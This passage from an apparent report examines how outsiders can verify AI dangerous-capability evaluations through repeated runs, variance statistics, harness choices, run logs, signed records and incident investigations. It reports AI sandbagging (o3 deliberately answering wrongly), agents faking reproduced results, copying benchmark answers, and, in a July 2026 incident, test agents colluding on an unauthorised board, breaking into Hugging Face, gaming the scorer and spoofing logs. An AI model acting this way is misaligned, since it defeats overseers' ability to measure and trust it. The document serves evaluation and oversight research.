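Amazon and Google rent out enclaves as general-purpose computers, but Ansari found no provider that let customers request an attested answer through its ordinary language-model API, and none that offered zero-knowledge proofs. The technology for attested answers already exists, so Ansari attributes their absence to what the companies choose to sell, and estimates that they could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years.

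The review did not cover Microsoft Azure as a separate provider. Bicakci describes an Azure service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions of the model, software and standing instructions it has approved. Such a service could show which model gave each answer in an evaluation, but the evaluator would still have to log the questions, score the answers and sign the total score.

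## Repeated measurement: how far a second run should agree with the first

An attested score describes one run of one test, but a regulator wants to know what the model usually does. The obvious way to find out is to run the test again. This requires only access to the model and the test, not the weights or the developer's random seed, so it is often the only check an outsider can do.

The new score will rarely equal the old one. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, which tests how well AI agents re-run published machine-learning experiments, split a measured score Y into three parts:

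Y = μ + D + ε

Here μ is the average score the experiment would give if run endlessly as described. D is the shift caused by departing from the description, for example by using a different scoring script. ε is chance variation, which averages to zero. More runs reduce the uncertainty from ε but do not change D. Fraud, honest error and a change of harness all contribute to D, and a verifier can detect them only when their effects are large compared with ε.

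### When 18 becomes 27

Suppose the verifier repeats the invented evaluation and the model solves 27 of the 100 tasks instead of 18. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate. For the difference between two scores p1 and p2, each from n tasks, it is

√[ p1(1 − p1)/n + p2(1 − p2)/n ] = √[ 0.18 × 0.82/100 + 0.27 × 0.73/100 ] ≈ 0.059,

or 5.9 points. The gap of 9 points is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. Two honest runs would differ by at least that much about one time in eight, and researchers usually want about two standard errors before they take a difference seriously. So the repeat does not show that the developer misreported anything.

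It does damage the safety case, because the two runs average 22.5 and the case requires fewer than 20. The verifier can reject the case for that reason without accusing anyone.

This calculation treats each run's 100 tasks as a fresh random draw from a large pool. If both runs use the same 100 tasks, the scores should vary less, since a task that was too hard in the first run is usually too hard in the second. Researchers have to measure how much less the scores vary.

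### Sixty thousand runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how far repeated runs agree on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported fault in real software, and automated tests check whether it succeeded. They tested three open models with each of two harnesses, both at the temperature the model's makers recommend and at temperature 0. They ran each of these twelve set-ups ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all.

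Within each set-up, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation, the typical distance of one run from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

| Model and harness | Temperature | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 21.4%, 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 19.8%, 25.2% |
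| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8%, 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 18.2%, 21.4% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 | 61.8%, 65.0% |

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier, because rounding differences remain and the model's tools add variation. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task at temperature 0 diverged at the 94th token, and only one solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues note that scores sometimes varied more at temperature 0, but this may be chance, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

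A verifier should worry more about the DeepSWE-preview rows. Setting the temperature to 0 lowered that model's average by 11 points, far more than chance would explain. A developer could use this setting to cut a dangerous-capability score by a third and defend the choice as good for reproducibility. Devstral-2 showed no such drop, so a verifier can't apply the same correction to every model.

As expected, scores varied less on a fixed set of tasks than they would on fresh tasks. For a score of 63.5% on 500 fresh tasks, the usual formula gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points, whereas Devstral-2's on the fixed set was 1.1. Scores vary more on a smaller test, so the study's median standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 3.4 points on 100 tasks of the same kind. On that basis, the gap between 18 and 27 is about 1.9 standard errors, which is suspicious but inconclusive.

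Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs it takes to detect a real difference between two systems, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm. At the median standard deviation, a difference of 5 points takes 2 runs of each system, 2 points takes 9, and 1 point takes 36. Contesting a reported score is harder, because the developer ran the test only once and more runs by the verifier can't reduce the chance variation in that result. If ten repeats of the invented test average 24, with a standard error of about 1.1 points, the verifier can be confident that the model usually solves 20 or more of these tasks. But the reported 18 is only about 1.7 single-run standard errors below the new average, so it could be the honest result of an unlucky run. Repeats are therefore better for checking whether the model meets the threshold than for checking whether the developer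 told the truth.

### How many attempts count

Most reports give a figure called pass@1, the probability that the model solves a task in one attempt. An attacker can usually try again. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If a model solved a task in c of m runs, the estimates for that task are

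pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A model that solved a task in 3 of 10 runs has a pass@2 of 53% and a pass^2 of 7%. The score for the whole test is the average over its tasks.

DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness had a pass@1 of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5), but only 15.5% in all five (pass^5). The largest gain in any set-up from allowing five attempts instead of one was 24.9 points.

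For the invented evaluation, a pass@1 of 18% is compatible with very different levels of danger. With five attempts per task, the pass rate stays at 18% if the model always solves only the same 18 tasks, but rises to 63% if it has an 18% chance at every task. One run can't distinguish these two models. A threshold of "fewer than 20" means little until the developer specifies in the safety case how many attempts are allowed.

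### Hard tasks and erratic models

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, borrow a statistic from psychology and medicine that distinguishes the two. The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks, which is large when some tasks are much harder than others. σ_w² is the variance within a task, which is large when the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. An ICC of 1 would mean that each task gives the same result on every attempt. Mustahsan and colleagues adopt the convention that an ICC of 0.75 or more is good reliability and less than 0.5 is poor.

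They ran most of their models 64 times on each question from two benchmarks: GAIA, which requires reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. The ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES and from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6% of questions correctly with an ICC of 0.30, so about 70% of the variance was between attempts at the same question. GPT-5 reached 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. The ICC estimates settled after 8 to 16 attempts per question on the more structured tasks, and after 32 or more on the complex ones.

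Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have a low ICC without being erratic. The ICC is also low when the tasks are all about equally hard for the model, which is likely in a dangerous-capability test where the model fails nearly every task. They go too far in advising people to trust an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC improves too, because with enough runs, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% is real even if the ICC does not improve.

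The statistic is most useful for working out how much a fixed test should vary. When each task ends in success or failure, the standard deviation of the score on the same n tasks is

√[ (1 − ICC) × p(1 − p) / n ].

In the invented evaluation, the gap between 18 and 27 tasks is 2.2 standard errors if the ICC is 0.5, which can be noise. If the ICC is 0.78, the gap is 3.3 standard errors, and the verifier should ask the developer for an explanation. Hardly any developer reports the ICC.

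A verifier with results for each task can do better still. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for comparing two agents on the same questions, and it works equally well for two runs of one model. It ignores the tasks on which the runs agree. If a tasks succeeded only in the first run and b only in the second, the test computes

χ² = (|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b),

and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Suppose 15 tasks succeeded in both runs, 3 only in the developer's and 12 only in the verifier's. Then χ² is 4.3, and chance is a poor explanation. If only 8 succeeded in both, with 10 and 19 in one run alone, χ² is 2.2 and chance explains it well enough. The totals are 18 and 27 both times.

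Repeats have a limit that the same decomposition makes plain. With n tasks and T runs of each, the variance of the average score as an estimate of the model's ability on all tasks of this kind is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT).

More runs shrink only the second term. If the model's true rate is 24% and the ICC is 0.5, one run of 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. Ten runs of the same 100 tasks reduce it to 3.2, while one run of 1,000 different tasks reduces it to 1.4. An evaluator who can write more tasks should do so before repeating the existing ones. A verifier who inherits a fixed test can only repeat it, and so learns more about the model's behavior on those 100 tasks than about its hacking in general.

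### Passes that do not recur

The models in the study of 60,000 runs were well behind the leading models. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, October 2026) tested stronger ones. It ran 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments, five more times each with five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark sorts scores into three bands, which are pass, partial and fail. Depending on the model, between 18% and 46% of the tasks were unstable, meaning that their five repeats did not all fall in the same band.

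They then applied the same rule to public results from Terminal-Bench, in which models work at a computer's command line, and treated the earliest of five runs as the recorded one. Of 180 recorded passes, 68 had at least one failure among the other four runs. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figure was 21 of 43.

Sediqin and colleagues emphasise that the recorded pass was usually the model's better run. Much of this is expected, because a repeat can hardly improve on a pass, so repeats that differ are mostly worse. For the same reason, recorded failures tended to improve when repeated, and the average change over all tasks was close to zero. The finding is therefore not evidence that anyone selected the good runs.

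Failures deserve more attention in a dangerous-capability test because they count as evidence of safety. The five models had 74 recorded failures on the 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, and in 21 of those cases the repeats did not all fall in the same band. A safety case that lists what a model "cannot do" after one attempt at each task probably includes several things the model can sometimes do.

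Five repeats are an unreliable test of whether any one task is stable. A model that passes 90% of the time will fail at least once in five runs 41% of the time. The rule can also miss disagreement with the original run. Gemini 3.6 Flash had one recorded pass whose five repeats all scored zero, and the task counted as stable because the repeats agreed with one another. Sediqin and colleagues ran two separate rounds of repeats with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same configuration. In one round, 25.3% of 87 tasks were unstable, and in the other, 46.0% of 50 tasks drawn from those 87 were. At the 25.3% rate, a random draw of 50 would have contained about 13 unstable tasks, but they found 23. They offer no cause for the difference. A regulator who set a limit on instability would have to allow for differences of this size.

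### The lowest of ten runs

Chance variation becomes a tool for a developer who may choose which run to report. Suppose the model's true success rate is 24%, so that it should fail the requirement of fewer than 20 tasks. With 100 fresh tasks in each run, a single run falls below 20 about 15% of the time. If the developer makes ten runs and reports the lowest, the chance that it falls below 20 is

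1 − (1 − 0.15)^10,

which comes to about 79% with the unrounded figure for a single run.

The assumption of fresh tasks matters a great deal here. On a fixed set of 100 tasks of which the model solves 24 on average, the scores vary less and the trick works less well:

| Tasks | One run below 20 | Lowest of ten below 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh in each run | 15% | 79% |
| Fixed, ICC of 0.5 | 7% | 51% |
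| Fixed, ICC of 0.78 | 1% | 12% |

Sediqin and colleagues estimated 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their larger set of tasks. Even then, a developer willing to make 56 runs would have a 50% chance of getting at least one below the threshold.

A register of runs would expose the missing nine, but only if someone follows up on the gaps. Social scientists already register planned experiments, but this has not ensured that the results are made public. *Research-grade AI* (Weech, 2026) describes a check by the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences on more than 5,000 hypotheses that economists had registered in advance. Eight to nine years later, the team could find public results for only 42%.

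Selecting which score to report can also be open and harmless. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports the higher of each model's scores from two harnesses and states that it does so. This is fair to the models compared with the paper's own. In a dangerous-capability test, reporting the highest honestly obtained score is also the cautious choice, but the developer has an interest in reporting the lowest.

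### When the harness outweighs the noise

The differences so far have been a few points, but a change of harness can move a score by tens of points. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in one harness and 34.9% in the other, a gap about nineteen times the median standard deviation between runs.

A larger gap appeared in September 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, and the foundation published both results the same day. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes long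 conversations.

The testers also allowed different amounts of reasoning for those two headline scores, but the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. At the "max" setting the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and at "high" they were 54.8% and 99.9%. With reasoning turned off, the model still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again every time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI measured this itself and had an interest in a high score, but ARC Prize's later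 results for Astra point the same way.

Scores from different harnesses are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter and the lower from the standard harness. TNW admits that it made the same comparison without a caveat in its own launch coverage.

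ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the adapter to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A safety case about misuse needs the second kind of measurement, because attackers will use whatever harness works best. A developer with a reason to want a low score could get one by choosing a plain, "neutral" harness, and repeating the test in that harness would confirm the score to within a few points. A verifier should therefore run the test once in the developer's harness to check the report, and spend the rest of the budget on a harness that brings out more of the model's ability.

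### OpenAI's o3 and Epoch AI

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch AI, the research institute that created the test, published its own result of about 10% on 18 April 2025.

Chance cannot account for the 15-point gap, which would be almost three standard errors even on a test of only 100 problems. But nobody showed that OpenAI had misreported its result, and the difference had several possible innocent explanations. Dataconomy (2025) notes that OpenAI's head of research had attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model could use a lot of computation on each problem. OpenAI's published results had included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's. The public version of o3 was also tuned for chat and products.

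Epoch had found a similar gap with the smaller o3-mini. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes a comment in which Epoch suggests that a stronger harness, more computation or a different set of problems may have caused the gap, and adds, "We lack full insight into their methods." An outside run could show that the two numbers disagreed, but explaining why would have required the developer's run record, with the model version, the harness and the computing budget for each problem.

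In this case the developer reported the higher score, as expected from a company advertising a product. In a safety case, the developer has an incentive to report a low score instead. An outsider with a weaker harness would then get an even lower score and appear to confirm the claim of safety.

### Choosing the tolerance in advance

Social scientists tested their own literature on a large scale in the Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE) project, which involved 865 researchers and published its main papers in April 2026. The results show how much the outcome of such tests depends on the definition of agreement.

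One part, *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), resembles re-execution. It tried to reproduce the published numbers in 600 papers by applying the same analysis to the same data. Data were available for only 144 of the papers. The team obtained source data for 38 others and assessed 143 papers in total. It rated 53.6% of these as precisely reproducible, or 73.5% when it also accepted effects within 15% of the original or p-values within 0.05 of it. Missing data was by far the larger obstacle. The team confirmed the results of about 105 of the 600 papers and could not determine whether most of the rest were reproducible. Weech adds that the rates were highest where researchers had shared their code as well as their data.

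Another part of SCORE, reported in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested 274 claims from 164 papers on new data. By the most familiar standard, a statistically significant result in the original pattern, 55.1% of the claims replicated. The team also tried thirteen definitions of success, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) examined those definitions and concluded that, with one original study and one replication of typical sample size, none can reliably show whether the replication succeeded.

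A developer and a verifier who argue about tolerance after they have seen both scores can therefore each find a respectable definition that suits them. They should fix the rule before the repeat. Wang and colleagues offer a good model for one. Five people independently re-ran each published experiment, and the rule accepts a value within

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/5),

where x̄ is the average of the five results, s is their standard deviation, and t is 2.78 for five runs and 95% confidence. The range never shrinks below 1% of the average on either side. It allows both for chance in the new value and for uncertainty about the average.

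Suppose a verifier repeats the invented evaluation five times and the model solves 20, 22, 24, 27 and 27 tasks. The average is 24 and the standard deviation is 3.1, so the rule's accepted range is about 15 to 33. The developer's 18 is well inside that range, although all five repeats scored higher. With a very large number of repeats and the same spread, the range would narrow only to about 18 to 30.

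Such a rule also favours noisy experiments, because it accepts a wider range of results when the repeats vary more, so a developer could benefit from an unstable test environment. The verifier should also set a maximum spread and treat any evaluation that exceeds it as too weak to support the claim.

### AI agents as cheap re-runners

Repeats cost money, and re-running somebody else's experiment also takes expert time. Weech hopes for "push-button reproducibility checks", in which software takes in a study's code and data and runs the check.

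The largest controlled trial so far was discouraging. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (June 2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and asked them to reproduce results from leading social science journals. Teams without AI reproduced 94%, teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant reproduced 91%, and teams that left ChatGPT to work with minimal supervision reproduced 37%. The teams without AI also found significantly more of the major coding errors than the assisted teams. Brodeur and colleagues consider the 37% a likely lower bound on what AI can do, and later agents have done much better on a different kind of work.

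In ReproBridge, Wang and colleagues began with 1,463 results from 36 machine-learning papers. The five human reproducers confirmed 70.3% of them. Another 12.5% ran but gave incompatible numbers, 12.7% would not run because of missing files or faulty code, and the rest needed too much computing power or access to restricted resources. Four AI models then tried to reproduce the 1,029 confirmed results. Using the originally released code, they succeeded on 67.6% to 89.2%, averaging 76.4%. The average rose to 92.6% when another agent first repaired the code and recorded the installation steps, the commands and the reasons for each choice.

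The cost was modest. With the released code, model fees for all 36 papers ranged from $392 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to $3,480 for Claude Opus 5, or $11 to $97 per paper. Preparing the improved package added about $140 per paper. These figures exclude the graphics chips, which may be the main expense in a large evaluation.

The agents attempted only results that people had already reproduced, so their success rates measure how often an agent confirms a sound result. The experiment did not test how often an agent notices an unsound one, which is a serious gap for a verifier because the purpose of a check is to catch unsound results.

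Some of the successes were also not real. The agents could see the published number while they worked, and some reached it without doing the measurement. For Gemini 3.8 Flash with the released code, an AI auditor rejected 173 of 869 matching results. In one case, an agent measured a running time of 32.5 seconds but reported a projection of 206 seconds instead. Two people checked 818 outcomes by hand and found 39 invalid. The better of two AI auditors had missed 8 of these, and the other had missed 15. Each had wrongly flagged 4 of the 779 valid outcomes.

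A verifier who uses an agent can remove the temptation by withholding the developer's score from it. The agent gets the harness, the tasks and access to the model, and somebody else compares its result with the reported 18. Since preserved instructions helped so much, a regulator could also require developers to submit such a package with each evaluation.

### Which results to re-run

Even with cheap agents, a verifier may not be able to re-run everything. Suppose a safety case cites 50 experimental results, 5 of them false, and the verifier re-runs 10 at random. The probability of picking at least one false result is

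1 − C(45, 10) / C(50, 10) ≈ 69%.

That is a reasonable deterrent to a developer who habitually falsifies results. If only one result is false, the probability of re-running it falls to 10/50, or 20%, and the verifier would have to re-run 48 of the 50 to have a 95% chance of including it. The verifier may also re-run a false result without recognising it. If a repeat is noisy enough to miss half of the false results it tests, the chance of detection falls from 20% to 10%.

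A developer who falsifies a single result is unlikely to pick it at random and will choose one that decides the safety case, like the 18 that has to stay below 20. The verifier can identify such results by asking, for each of the 50, whether the safety case would still hold without it. The verifier needs to re-run those results every time instead of selecting them at random.

If the argument depends mainly on one result and the verifier always re-runs it, the verifier should still choose the other re-runs at random, because a developer who knew which results would be checked could safely falsify the rest. With ten re-runs in total, nine remain for the other 49 results, and the chance of re-running any particular one falls only from 20% to 18%. The developer should commit to all 50 results before learning which ones the verifier has drawn.

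## What run records reveal when outsiders read them

Epoch AI could not explain why its scores for o3 differed from OpenAI's because it did not have OpenAI's run records. An outsider who has the records can see what the model did on each task, and sometimes finds that the score measured something other than what was intended. How much to trust that finding depends on who wrote the records, who could alter them and who decided which parts to share.

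### The Inspect log

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes the file that Inspect writes for each run. Its header holds the task, the model, the settings, the time, the number of tokens used, the total score and whether the run finished. Each input has its own entry with the expected answer, the model's output, the score, and a transcript of messages and events. Inspect writes a log even when a run crashes or somebody interrupts it. A reader can export the settings from the log and use them to rerun the evaluation.

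By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and replies only for the first few calls to each model and for failed calls, but the evaluator can set it to keep them all. For most large providers, it also keeps every request's ID. If an outside evaluator tested the model through the developer's API, a verifier can give these IDs to the developer and ask whether its records match. This comparison provides little evidence when the developer tests its own model, because both sets of records are the developer's.

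Suppose the model solved 20 tasks in the invented evaluation, and the developer later changes two of them to "failed". If the developer uses Inspect's function for editing scores, the log keeps the old score, the new score, the editor's name and the reason, so a reader can ask about the change. The reason may be a good one, such as the documentation's example of a bug in the model that graded the answers.

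But the developer can also load the log, change any field directly and save it to the same place. The edit history is just another field, so the developer can leave it blank. UK AISI warns users that "whoever wrote a log controls every field in it", and describes no hash or signature that would expose a rewrite. Inspect's edit history is useful among colleagues who trust one another, but a verifier who doesn't trust the developer needs a hash of the original log, held by an outside witness.

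Inspect's retry function reuses the tasks that an interrupted run completed and writes a new log file alongside the old one, so a verifier should ask for both files. The function also runs code specified in the log, and UK AISI advises using it only on logs you trust. A verifier who wants to retry a developer's log should therefore do so on an isolated machine.

### Faults that a score conceals

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of logs from public benchmarks and leaderboards. They compared the faults they found with reports from several evaluators, including UK AISI and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do.

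Some of the faults raised scores. Agents that were supposed to research a question on the web found the benchmark's dataset in a public repository and copied the answers. In capture-the-flag exercises, agents found published solutions that contained the hidden string. On SWE-bench, agents looked up the later fix in the project's version history. Kirgis and colleagues give these as examples and do not count how often they happened.

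Faults that lower the score matter more in a dangerous-capability test. Kirgis and colleagues collect several from other researchers' work that a table of results would show only as failures. Errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks in some evaluations. Installing missing software packages raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10%. A scoring bug made METR underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks. UK AISI found models that refused parts of a cybersecurity test, some openly and others by stopping work without saying so. In a test by the evaluator Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer science questions wrongly because too high a score would count against it.

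Researchers tend to publish such figures when they have found something striking, so the figures don't show how common the faults are. For one benchmark, Kirgis and colleagues did measure a rate. In τ-Bench Airline, an AI agent plays an airline's customer service clerk and another model plays the customer. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 models on its 50 tasks:

1. They looked for tasks that almost every model failed, especially where the more capable models failed relatively more often.
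2. From these they wrote a rubric, a list of conditions for deciding whether a failure was the benchmark's fault.
3. Two AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied the rubric to the full transcripts.
4. People then checked every task by hand.

They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer broke the airline's written policy. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading. The models' average pass^5, the share of tasks a model solves five times out of five, was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the 25 without faults.

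If no model had ever reliably passed a faulty task, the average would have doubled exactly, to 41.6%. The reported rise is nearly that large, and the figures imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. The search could find only tasks that the benchmark had wrongly failed, because the rubric dismissed any run that the benchmark had marked as a success.

A developer that needs its model to score below a threshold has a reason to search the 18 solved tasks for shortcuts and leave the 82 failures unread. The verifier should therefore start with the failures. If 12 of those tasks are broken, the model solved 18 of the 88 working ones, or 20.5%, and the developer can no longer claim that the model solves fewer than a fifth.

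AI judges reduce the work of this reading but cannot settle which tasks are faulty. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 12 that the human reviewers considered sound, and missed two of the 25 faulty ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including nine sound ones, and missed one. These results probably overstate the judges' accuracy, because the human reviewers started from the judges' list. Human reviewers also disagree with each other. A team at Amazon had separately examined the same benchmark, and it agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 tasks. Whoever decides which tasks are "broken" can change the score substantially, which is a good reason to set the exclusion rule before the run.

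Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that AI judges don't remove the need for evaluation, since somebody must then evaluate the judges. They reply that finding one kind of behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the task, and that reading a few logs closely is more informative than extra runs. The τ-Bench results mostly support them, but a close reading is useful only if the transcript is genuine.

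### Two proposals for machine-learning conferences

Reviewers of machine-learning papers face the same problem as verifiers on a larger scale, with thousands of results and no time to re-run them. In 2026, two groups proposed remedies based on opposite views of an author's own logs.

In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) propose that authors submit their logs with their papers. They surveyed papers accepted at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found public code for roughly 40% to 50%, though the share fell in 2025. Reviewers seldom use the code. In a small sample of submissions that the three had handled, 16 came with code, and only two of the 48 reviews mentioned it.

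The first check covers the logs of training and testing, which most researchers already keep. A reviewer compares the logs with the paper and rates them as consistent, inconclusive or inconsistent. The second check covers how the score was calculated. Authors submit the model's outputs and the scoring code, and a reviewer reads the code and runs it. Five experienced reviewers tried this on two example scripts. The short one took them about 5 minutes, and the long one took 45 minutes to an hour.

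Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that forging a consistent log is "easily done nowadays with an AI". They mainly hope to catch careless authors and to make a forger's excuses less believable, because nobody forges a whole set of supporting files by accident.

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, put no trust in logs that authors control. They object that an author decides what to log, which runs to share and whether to edit them first. They ask for "experiment nonrepudiation", which means that a tamper-evident record ties the reported numbers to one particular computation, and the author can neither alter nor deny it afterwards. Their program K-Veritas works as follows:

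1. The author puts a short prefix before the usual command, and K-Veritas starts the experiment and watches it.
2. It copies everything the experiment prints, picks out the scores, and hashes the source files before and after the run.
3. Every second, it records how hard the processor, memory and graphics chip are working.
4. It combines all of this into one hash and sends only the hash to an outside service.
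5. The service signs the hash with a key that the author never holds.

The service also registers each run when it ends, including runs that failed or the author interrupted, so the final report shows how many runs took place and how many the author kept. Authors have little extra work. The larger burden falls on the operator of the signing service, which Keita and Homan think should be an independent non-profit. They estimate that conferences could require such records three to eight years after first adopting them.

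The proposals catch different things:

| Problem | Logs and scoring code go to a reviewer | An outside service signs the record |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring code rejects correct answers | Yes, if the reviewer notices the bug | No, the service signs the wrong score |
| The author changes a number in the paper after the run | Only if the author forgets to change the files too | Yes |
| The author reports the best of several runs | Only if traces remain in the logs | Yes, if every run took place under the observer |
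| The author invents the outputs | No, unless the forgery is careless | Only crude inventions |

K-Veritas reads scores from what the experiment prints, so a one-line script that prints "accuracy 94" would get a signed record. The hardware measurements are supposed to expose this, since serious training keeps a graphics chip busy, but they are much less useful for short runs. One of the 43 records in the public registry covers a 1.8-second evaluation with no recorded processor or graphics activity, and its report states that there was too little data to judge. Many safety evaluations would have the same problem, because the machine that K-Veritas monitors does little work when the harness sends questions to a model on someone else's computers.

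Keita and Homan admit that an author who controls the operating system could feed the observer false measurements. There may be an easier attack that they don't list. The service receives only a hash, so it relies on the program on the author's machine to hash what really happened. An author who altered that program might get an invented record signed without touching the operating system. Running the observer in a secure enclave, with an attestation of its code, would make this much harder. Keita and Homan name hardware-backed attestation as their next step.

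A regulator could require both a signed record to preserve the evidence and a reviewer to read it. What happened to those 16 submissions suggests that, for safety cases, review is the more neglected of the two.

### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a rare case of outsiders reading a leading developer's internal run records after an incident. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and read messages and transcripts that the agents had produced. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*,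 the three were not paid.

The records showed that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that within four hours the agents had a method of cheating that worked throughout the evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, a motive nobody could have inferred from the evaluation's scores.

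OpenAI influenced what the investigators could examine and publish. It defined the incident as the week from 7 to 13 July, but the investigators apparently looked further back, since Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI could also redact the report. The investigators state that, apart from redactions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. This assurance is useful because it comes from them and not from OpenAI, but it covers only what OpenAI cut from their text and cannot cover records they never saw.

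Hugging Face had published its own account of the intrusion. A victim's records are a good check on a developer's because the developer cannot edit them. They can confirm that the attack happened and show what it reached, but they contain little about why the agents did it. The investigators depended on OpenAI's files for that.

Six days was also short by METR's own standard. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should establish which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and whether the agents tried to deceive people. Investigators should then look for the root cause, for example by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded such behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

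noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Greenblatt mentions that the agents tried to tamper with logs to fool the scorer, which probably explains at least some of the spoofing. Verifiers usually worry that the developer will falsify records, but here the models under test also had an incentive to do so, because a false log might earn them a pass. An honest developer could therefore hand over a false transcript without knowing it.

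The remedy is to keep the recorder out of the model's reach. In K-Veritas's mode for AI agents, a recording program adds each action to a hash chain before the action takes effect. Keita and Homan reject any design that only instructs an agent to log its own actions, since a bug could make the agent skip an entry. For tests of hacking ability, the recorder should also run on a separate machine.

### Rebuilding an incident from its report

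Most incidents never get an investigation like METR's, so outsiders have only a news story or a company's statement, which usually describes the damage and names a cause. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) test the alleged cause by experiment. Their system, ROGUE-AI, builds an offline copy of the reported situation and a second copy that lacks only that cause, then runs AI agents in both.

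One of their examples is an incident from July 2025, when a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The report blamed the fact that the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. In the first copy, running the software's tests wipes the live records. In the second, the control, the tests use a temporary database. The effect of the blamed hazard is the difference between two probabilities:

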